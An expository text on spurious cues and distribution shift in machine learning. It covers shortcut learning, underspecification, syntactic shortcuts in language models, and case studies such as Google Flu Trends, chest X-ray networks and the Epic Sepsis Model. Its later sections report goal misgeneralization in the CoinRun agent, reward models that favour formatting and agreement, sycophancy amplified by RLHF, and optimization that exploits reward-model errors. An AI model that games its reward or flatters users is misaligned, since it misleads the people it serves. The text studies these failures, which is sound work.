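They then trained a max-margin classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, adding a two-valued cue to each image. In the test data the cue always indicated the wrong class. Test accuracy was lower when the cue had correlated more strongly with the class in training. The argument is only an informal guide to real networks, but the failures occur in them too. When they drew a line on CIFAR-10 photographs and made its colour correlate with the class, a ResNet (a common type of image network) lost 10% or more of its accuracy after the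 shift.

In another experiment, a ResNet was trained to tell cats from dogs. Most of the training pictures had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, but tint was not correlated with species. When all the test pictures were greenish, accuracy fell by 20% or more. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. People could not see this correlation by looking at the pictures.

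### Statistical skew

Training also stops eventually, whereas the max-margin result describes training that continues forever. If shape is always ±1, so that there is no geometric skew, and both weights start at zero, then every training case has the same initial loss. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of outcome × cue. That average is 1 for shape and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for colour, so colour gains 70% as much weight as shape in the first step.

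Later steps hardly undo this. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, e^(−score on the correct side), under which a case has less influence on the weights the better its score. Colour stops gaining weight when the cases where it is right pull as hard as those where it is wrong:

0.85 × e^(−colour weight) = 0.15 × e^(colour weight)

The solution is 0.87, half of colour's log-odds of 1.73. Shape's weight keeps growing because shape predicts the label in every case, but it grows only logarithmically with training time. The ratio of colour's weight to shape's shrinks towards zero, as the max-margin result requires, but halving it requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

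Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for tasks without geometric skew. Colour's influence relative to shape's declines in proportion to 1 / ln(time), multiplied by a factor that is zero if colour is uninformative and rises with colour's validity. They call this effect a statistical skew because it comes from how often the cue is right. In the tiny example, shape's weight is always larger than colour's, so reversing colour lowers the scores without changing any answers.

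To test whether statistical skew affects neural networks, they had to rule out geometric skew. They made two copies of every training image, one with an added cue that agreed with the class and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing copy. Duplication changed how often the cue was right, but both groups still contained the same images, so neither was inherently harder. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the ten-to-one data were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on balanced data. The CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images, which kept overall accuracy low.

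Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when neither skew is present, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent does not rely on the spurious cue in these easy tasks. They don't extend that guarantee to deep networks or harder tasks, where they expect other causes of failure as well. Both skews arise from the minority of cases where the cue is wrong, and rebalancing methods work by giving those cases more weight.

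### Simplicity and salience

Neither mechanism requires colour to be easier to learn than shape, but the preference for colour is stronger when it is. Neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns even when more complex ones predict equally well, which is called simplicity bias. Ye and colleagues give a photograph's background as an example of a simple pattern and the meaning of the object as a complex one. They add that large learning rates tend to favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small learning rates make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorize.

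"Simple" needs a definition, or the explanation becomes circular. Some studies call a cue simple if it separates the classes with a nearly straight line. Bombari and Mondelli measure simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance, which is the feature's variance in the direction where it varies most. The delta rule shows why this variance matters. If colour is coded as ±2 instead of ±1, its weight changes twice as fast at first and each unit of weight moves the prediction twice as far, so colour's contribution initially grows four times as fast.

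Psychologists had found a similar effect in animals, which they call overshadowing. When two signals always occur together before an event, the more noticeable one usually gains most of the strength, and the less noticeable one gains less than it would have alone. The Rescorla-Wagner equation produces this effect because it updates the strengths of both cues using the same error, each in proportion to the cue's salience, α. If α is 0.4 for a bright light and 0.1 for a faint tone, and the event supports a strength of 1, the light ends up with 0.8 and the tone with 0.2, whereas the tone alone would have reached 1.

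In a related effect called blocking, a cue that already predicts an event keeps the learner from associating a new cue with that event. The standard demonstration is Kamin's experiment with a light and a tone. Something similar can happen in a neural network. If the background of an image already predicts most of the labels, little error remains from which the network can learn the object's shape.

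The parallel with blocking has limits. Kamin's rats had good reason to ignore the tone. A shock had followed both the light alone and the light with the tone, so a regression on all the trials would also give the tone a weight of zero. A network that neglects shape is ignoring evidence if its training data include cases where the background is wrong. The Rescorla-Wagner equation also stops changing the weights once the total prediction is right, whereas the usual classification losses never quite reach zero, so shape can keep gaining weight slowly. The equation takes the cues and their salience as given, while a network constructs its cues from pixels or words during training.

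### When the data cannot choose

In overshadowing, if the light and the tone always occur together, any two weights that add up to 1 predict the event equally well. This matters well beyond animal learning, because the training data determine only the sum of the weights, while the salience of the cues and the starting point of learning determine how that sum is divided between them.

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose shape and colour each indicate the correct label in every training case. A classifier that gives more weight to shape and one that gives more weight to colour will both be 100% accurate on a held-out sample. If colour then indicates the correct label in only 10% of cases, the classifier that favours colour falls to 10% accuracy, while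 the other stays at 100%.

The best-known study of this is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Their basic design was to repeat a training procedure while changing little more than the random seed, a number that determines things such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training cases. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger image model. For text, they pretrained the language model BERT from five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models. They also tested models for retinal images, skin conditions, genetic data and kidney injury.

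Models with nearly identical scores on held-out data could behave quite differently on stress tests, which are sets of cases chosen to expose a particular weakness. The retinal models, for example, diverged on images from a type of camera not used for the training data. Choosing the model with the best held-out score would therefore not have helped much.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and deployment. The two-cue example is a mismatch, because the training data favour colour and every seed should produce much the same predictor. Retraining with different seeds can expose underspecification, but here it would falsely reassure a designer about colour, because all the copies would agree and fail together.

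*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by the number of different models one can train under constraints designed to keep them distinct. It concludes that empirical risk minimization (ERM) cannot guarantee good performance after a shift and that the designer has to supply more information about the task. The models in the study are several generations old, but the reasoning does not depend on their size.

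### Sentence structure as a cue in language models

Large language models can also learn shortcuts, even though their training data is far more varied than a collection of cows and camels. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests a shortcut in which a question's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, stands in for its subject. If questions about geography tend to have one pattern and questions about food another, a model can guess the subject from the pattern without attending to the meaning. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

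For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They worded the statements neutrally, so that only the pattern revealed the subject. Then they asked the models to complete facts in the usual pattern for their type or in a pattern from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrased the sentence to change its structure. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, first with the usual pattern and then with the pattern from another subject.

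| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The facts are the same on both sides of each arrow, so the drop of 41 to 54 points in the top row shows that the models had tied them to a sentence pattern. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. Substituting antonyms barely reduced accuracy in the usual pattern, which suggests that the models' answers depended little on what the statement claimed. But random words reduced accuracy to 24% or less, even with the parts of speech in the right order, so grammar alone cannot account for the results. The nonsense question about Paris therefore illustrates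 a failure that was not very common in the controlled test.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained on this artificial data. They used three tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with standard templates: judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), judging whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI), and summarizing news articles (Newsroom). When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, accuracy on familiar and foreign templates in the first two tasks was as follows.

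| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

This evidence is weaker. Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording and foreign if not. This method creates part of the drop, since a model that fails with one wording will probably also fail with a close synonym, whatever the reason. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative. By their own criteria, a model that relies on grammar should also do well with antonyms and random words in familiar templates. On the tweets, OLMo-2 scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with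 random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's steady scores on E-SNLI as memorization.

The study reports that borrowed sentence patterns can also affect whether a model refuses a request, so the shortcut may matter for more than accuracy. The study dates from September 2025 and did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so its results do not show whether newer models take the same shortcut. However, the controlled experiment gives no sign that increasing model size alone removes it.

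## What happens when a cue fails: documented cases

Shaib and colleagues built tests to check whether language models rely on sentence patterns, and found that they do. Outside the laboratory, people more often learn that a cue has failed from a bad forecast or a patient the model missed, and then have to work out the cause from incomplete records.

### Search terms and influenza

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used search queries as cues to estimate the level of influenza. The outcome it estimated was the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google tested 50 million common queries against the CDC's figures and combined the 45 that matched best in a linear model. The estimates appeared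 one to two weeks before the CDC's own.

Google Flu Trends' estimates were badly wrong twice. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the model missed the first American wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009. In the 2012–13 season it overestimated the level of illness and put the peak three weeks late. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that the model overestimated the peak by more than 140%. Google recalibrated the model after each failure and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

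The usual explanation for the overestimates is that news about influenza prompted healthy people to search for it. The same number of searches then corresponds to less illness, which is a concept shift. This explanation fits 2013 but not 2009, when the model underestimated influenza despite heavy news coverage of the pandemic. Google picked queries whose frequency matched the CDC's figures, which may explain the earlier failure. A query that simply becomes more common every winter would match those figures well but miss the first H1N1 wave, which came in spring. Search totals can't settle the question because they don't show which searchers were ill.

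The model may also have been better than its reputation. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls the widespread belief that it habitually overestimated flu levels "probably misplaced", because the most cited study of its errors followed an unusually bad season. Google never explained why it ended the service.

### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on images from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained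 on both systems had these results:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two systems together than on either one alone. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gives an AUC of about (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.86, even though this rule uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

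A network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own.

The hospital cue had inflated the network's first score of 0.931, but it couldn't help rank patients who all came from the same place. Although the score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, the network ranked patients there no worse than it did within either of its own hospital systems. It also did better there than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). The Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

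A second experiment gives better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. They varied only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
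| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the outcome, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals, but their performance in Indiana did not improve. This shows that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It is less certain whether this made them worse in Indiana, because the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest figures in the last column overlap.

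Later studies found the same pattern in networks that detect COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Networks trained on images from a single region also did poorly elsewhere, though the researchers had expected such images to cause fewer problems. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also reports high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones, and suggests that networks can pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned.

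Testing at another hospital will not expose a cue that works the same way everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many of NIH's X-rays of this condition show a tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

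### Clinicians' orders and sepsis

Something similar may have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, a system in use at hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment improves survival. The model, released in 2018 by the medical records software company Epic Systems, calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour from cues in their record, including whether they have received antibiotics.

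In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

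Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic could also point to a study at another health system, MetroHealth, in which the warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

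The 2021 result doesn't show that any particular cue had failed, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently and the hospital had also changed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, whereas the Michigan team used a definition closer to that of government agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of onset.

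Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined timing more closely by recalculating the AUC for 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan using only scores from before certain points in each stay. For patients with sepsis, the earliest of these points was usually the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis. They also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders.

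| Scores counted | Epic model's AUC | Baseline model's AUC | Sepsis cases the Epic model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | Not reported | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 0.51 | 20% |

Between the last two rows, the Epic model's AUC falls by 0.15 and the baseline's by 0.09. The baseline never used clinicians' orders, so losing them cannot explain its fall, which presumably reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier and from less data. The remaining difference of 0.06 is evidence that the Epic model relied on clinicians' suspicions. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, was suitably careful in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), where she said "we suspect" that the data encode those suspicions. The commentary *When the algorithm passes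 the test but fails the patient* treats it as settled that the model learned clinicians' suspicions and not physiology.

If the suspicion is right, the cue failed because it came too late, even though antibiotic orders still predicted sepsis. An early warning would be most useful for patients for whom nobody has ordered antibiotics yet, and the cue is missing for all of them.

The model's patients also changed when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the increase doesn't show that the model failed. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective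 surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

Changes in record-keeping can make a model's predictions worse even if the patients stay the same. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), researchers trained imitations of commercial sepsis models on public hospital records. The AUC of a network that used the cues from Epic's model fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes the drop to changes in the input variables, including the hospital's updated system of diagnosis codes. The network was not Epic's product, so the result shows only that such a model could deteriorate this way.

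Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026). The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Counting only scores from before the first relevant order lowered the new version's AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as a cue may have contributed to the original's poor performance. But Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and each health system tuned the new version on its own patients, so the improvement can't be attributed to one cue.

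The same score still means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need 37. If Emory used Michigan's threshold, it would get many more alerts than it needed to reach that target. Even with the right local threshold, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

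### Skill aimed at the wrong target

The predictors above failed by predicting less accurately than expected. A system that acts can also fail by competently doing something its designer didn't want. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles that can kill it to reach a coin at the far right. The agent, a program that learns by trial and error, receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

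In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always at the end, so the agent could earn the reward by learning to head for either the coin or the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

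*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The trained agent picked up coins that happened to be in its way and ran past the others. Counting the coins it collected, without comparing the result to the baseline, would have hidden this failure.

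More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin and ran to the end less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which a little variety was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level.

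Animals can make the same kind of mistake. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a sudden change in the environment makes an animal's once useful response to a cue harmful. Mayflies, for example, must lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarized light (light whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side) that its surface reflects. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies were mating over dry asphalt roads and laying their eggs on them, where the eggs die. The mayflies still detect polarized light as well as before, but asphalt reflects it too. Glossy black plastic sheets also attracted them, which suggests that they were responding to the polarized light rather than to anything else about roads.

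### Comparing the failures

| Case | What went wrong | Would a routine check reveal it? | Did the cue fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Large errors in both directions | Yes, once the CDC's figures appeared | Probably, but nobody has isolated the cause |
| X-ray networks | High accuracy did not carry over | No, if the test images came from the same hospitals | Yes, as the experiment with pneumonia rates shows |
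| Epic Sepsis Model, original version | No better than chance before clinicians acted | No, if the check covered the whole stay | Possibly, by arriving too late |
| CoinRun agent | It ran to the end and ignored the coin | No, if the coin stayed at the end | Yes, as moving the coin shows |
| Mayflies | They laid eggs on roads | Not applicable | Yes, as the tests with other surfaces show |

The strongest evidence comes from cases where researchers could change the cue themselves. For Flu Trends and the sepsis model, they had to work from records in which several things had changed at once.

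How quickly people notice that a cue has failed depends mostly on whether they learn the true outcome independently of the predictor. Flu Trends' errors became public because the CDC published its own figures soon after each estimate. But in the X-ray experiment, a developer who tested only on familiar hospitals would have preferred the networks that relied most on the hospital cue.

None of the three predictors reversed as colour does in the two-cue example. The Epic model's lowest AUC was 0.47, so reversing its ranking would give only 0.53. Flu Trends' estimates in 2013 were far too high, but they still rose and fell with the epidemic, though a few weeks late, so recalibration could correct part of the error.

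Recalibration would not help the CoinRun agent, and more practice on the original levels would only make it better at reaching the end of the level.

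## Cues that fail because someone acts on the prediction

A predictor can cause its own distribution shift once people act on its output. People may change a cue to get a more favorable prediction, a decision based on the prediction may change the outcome, or an optimizer (a procedure that searches for inputs with high scores) may find inputs that have the cue without the outcome. Most of the cues in the documented cases would have failed even if no one had used the predictor. For example, news coverage would have changed what people searched for even if Google had never published an influenza estimate.

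### People change the cue

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom are good, meaning they would repay a loan. A cue is present in 90% of the good applicants and 10% of the bad ones. Applicants then learn that the lender relies on this cue, and half of the bad applicants who lack it acquire it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants with the cue | 450 | 450 |
| Bad applicants with the cue | 50 | 275 |
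| Good applicants without the cue | 50 | 50 |
| Bad applicants without the cue | 450 | 225 |
| Share of those with the cue who are good | 90% | 62% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 67.5% |

Half of the applicants are still good, and the cue is as common among good applicants as before. But 55% of bad applicants now have it, up from 10%, so P(Y | X) has changed and this is a concept shift. If every bad applicant acquired the cue, only 47% of applicants with it would be good, so having it would count slightly against an applicant.

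The damage depends on how acquiring the cue changes the applicant. Suppose the cue is a habit of paying off debts every month, and adopting it turns a bad applicant into a good one. Then 675 of the 725 applicants with the cue (93%) would be good, and the lender would benefit from the effort applicants put into acquiring it.

Researchers call this kind of response strategic classification. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, simulate it with credit records. Each applicant weighs a lower predicted risk of default against the cost of changing a cue, which grows with the square of the change. The best choice is

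new value = old value − ε × (the model's weight on the cue)

where ε is larger for cues that are cheap to change. Applicants can change their number of open credit lines, for example, but not their age. The more heavily the model relies on a cue, the more they change it. In this simulation every applicant shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The lender in the table does worse because only bad applicants acquire the cue.

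The general claim is Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and many of the ideas to Donald Campbell in 1969 and the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. As an argument it needs three premises:

1. The measure is valid because of how high values arise when nobody is trying to produce them.
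2. Once decisions depend on the measure, someone gains by raising it.
3. Raising the measure alone is easier than raising the thing it measures.

A growing share of high values will therefore come from people who raised the measure but not the outcome it is meant to predict, so its validity falls. This argument has exceptions, although the adage is stated without any. A lender can make a cue a target without much harm if the cue is a cause of repayment or is very hard to fake.

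### Decisions change the outcome

A cue can also fail when nobody tries to manipulate it. In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

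Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. According to the doctors consulted for *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the likely reason was that hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate. The doctors thought asthmatics probably also notice trouble with their breathing sooner and so reach care faster.

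Treatment is a missing cause here, in the sense used for the employment example, and acting on the prediction would change how many patients receive it. In an invented example, 4% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% die without it. If 90% receive it, 5.6% die. If a hospital took this rate as a sign of low risk and gave intensive care to only 10% of asthmatics, 18.4% would die. A random held-out test would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatics in the test set received intensive care too.

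Nobody was harmed, because the project never used its most accurate models, neural networks, on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have repaired the asthma problem, such as by removing the cue or retraining without asthmatics, but nobody could read the networks to see what else they had learned. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network would have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change the weight it gave to asthma. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model to 14,199 of the patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the same explanation for those two cues.

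Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. A relation estimated from past data depends on how people behaved under the policy of the time, and people act partly on the policy they expect. A new policy can therefore change the relation, so the old relation may not reliably predict the new policy's effects. If firms rush to buy machines whenever a tax credit is about to expire, for example, a model fitted to years of temporary credits would overestimate the effect of a permanent one.

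Unlike Goodhart's law, Lucas's argument applies even when nobody wants a higher score. It doesn't establish how much the relation will change, which may be very little if the policy is minor or few people notice it. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. In the asthma case, that would mean predicting the risk of death under a specified treatment. But the records include few untreated asthmatics, and Caruana and colleagues point out that randomizing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

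### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write θ for a model's parameters, such as its weights, and D(θ) for the joint distribution of cues and outcomes that results when people use that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

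A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model's use produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model back.

For a simple case, let the model predict a single number θ, and let the outcome have a mean of a + εθ. Here a is the mean outcome when the prediction is zero, and ε is how far the mean moves when the prediction rises by one. With squared loss, retraining sets the new prediction equal to the latest mean, which gives

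next θ = a + εθ

stable θ = a / (1 − ε)

If a is 10 and the first prediction is 0, repeated retraining gives these results:

| ε | Stable point | Successive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … |
| −0.5 | 6.67 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … |
| −1 | 5 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 … |
| 1.5 | −20 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 … |

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by ε, so retraining converges if ε is between −1 and 1. A hospital that kept retraining the asthma model might see something like the alternation at ε = −1. It would send asthmatics home, learn from the deaths that asthma is dangerous, go back to admitting asthmatics, and learn from their survival that asthma is safe.

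Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. They define ε as the most that the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, using a standard distance between distributions. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. In the example γ equals β, so the threshold is 1. Retraining can fail if the loss lacks either property or ε reaches the threshold. A stable point may not even exist. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, every retraining reverses the last one.

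In the single-number example, the stable prediction is also optimal as long as the prediction doesn't affect how much outcomes vary around their mean. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where it does. A cue X is +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX that an event will happen, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable θ is μ / (1 − ε), but the optimal θ is μ / (1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, then for X = +1 the stable model predicts 75%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true probability is then 77%. Its average squared loss is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction makes the event more predictable.

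A low performative risk therefore doesn't mean that a model is useful. A bank that charges risky borrowers high interest makes them more likely to default, which helps confirm the bank's prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from those outcomes, which raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework doesn't include a comparison with using no model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one.

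### How a reward model acquires its cues

Developers of language models can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, r, such that

P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The developer can then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-*n* sampling. The reward here is itself a prediction from cues, unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong target.

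Any feature that is more common in preferred answers can become a cue to quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used only formatting as a cue would learn to add ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 to the score of every formatted answer, whether or not the formatting helped.

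They then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared reward models' preferences with people's on 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, but on only about 15% for formatting. Averaged over these three features, length, and agreement with the user, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

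Agreement is a harder case because people reward it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how comparisons that favour agreement produce a biased reward, which optimization then amplifies. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still have this bias.

### What optimization does to the cue

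A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still fail once an optimizer uses it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious cue raises the reward of the worst one, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose the language model initially produces them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. Optimization multiplies each frequency by e^(optimization strength × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

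| Strength of optimization | Frequency of the worst output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 48% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Weak optimization mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Strong optimization then finds the rare outputs on which the reward model is wrong. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the problem.

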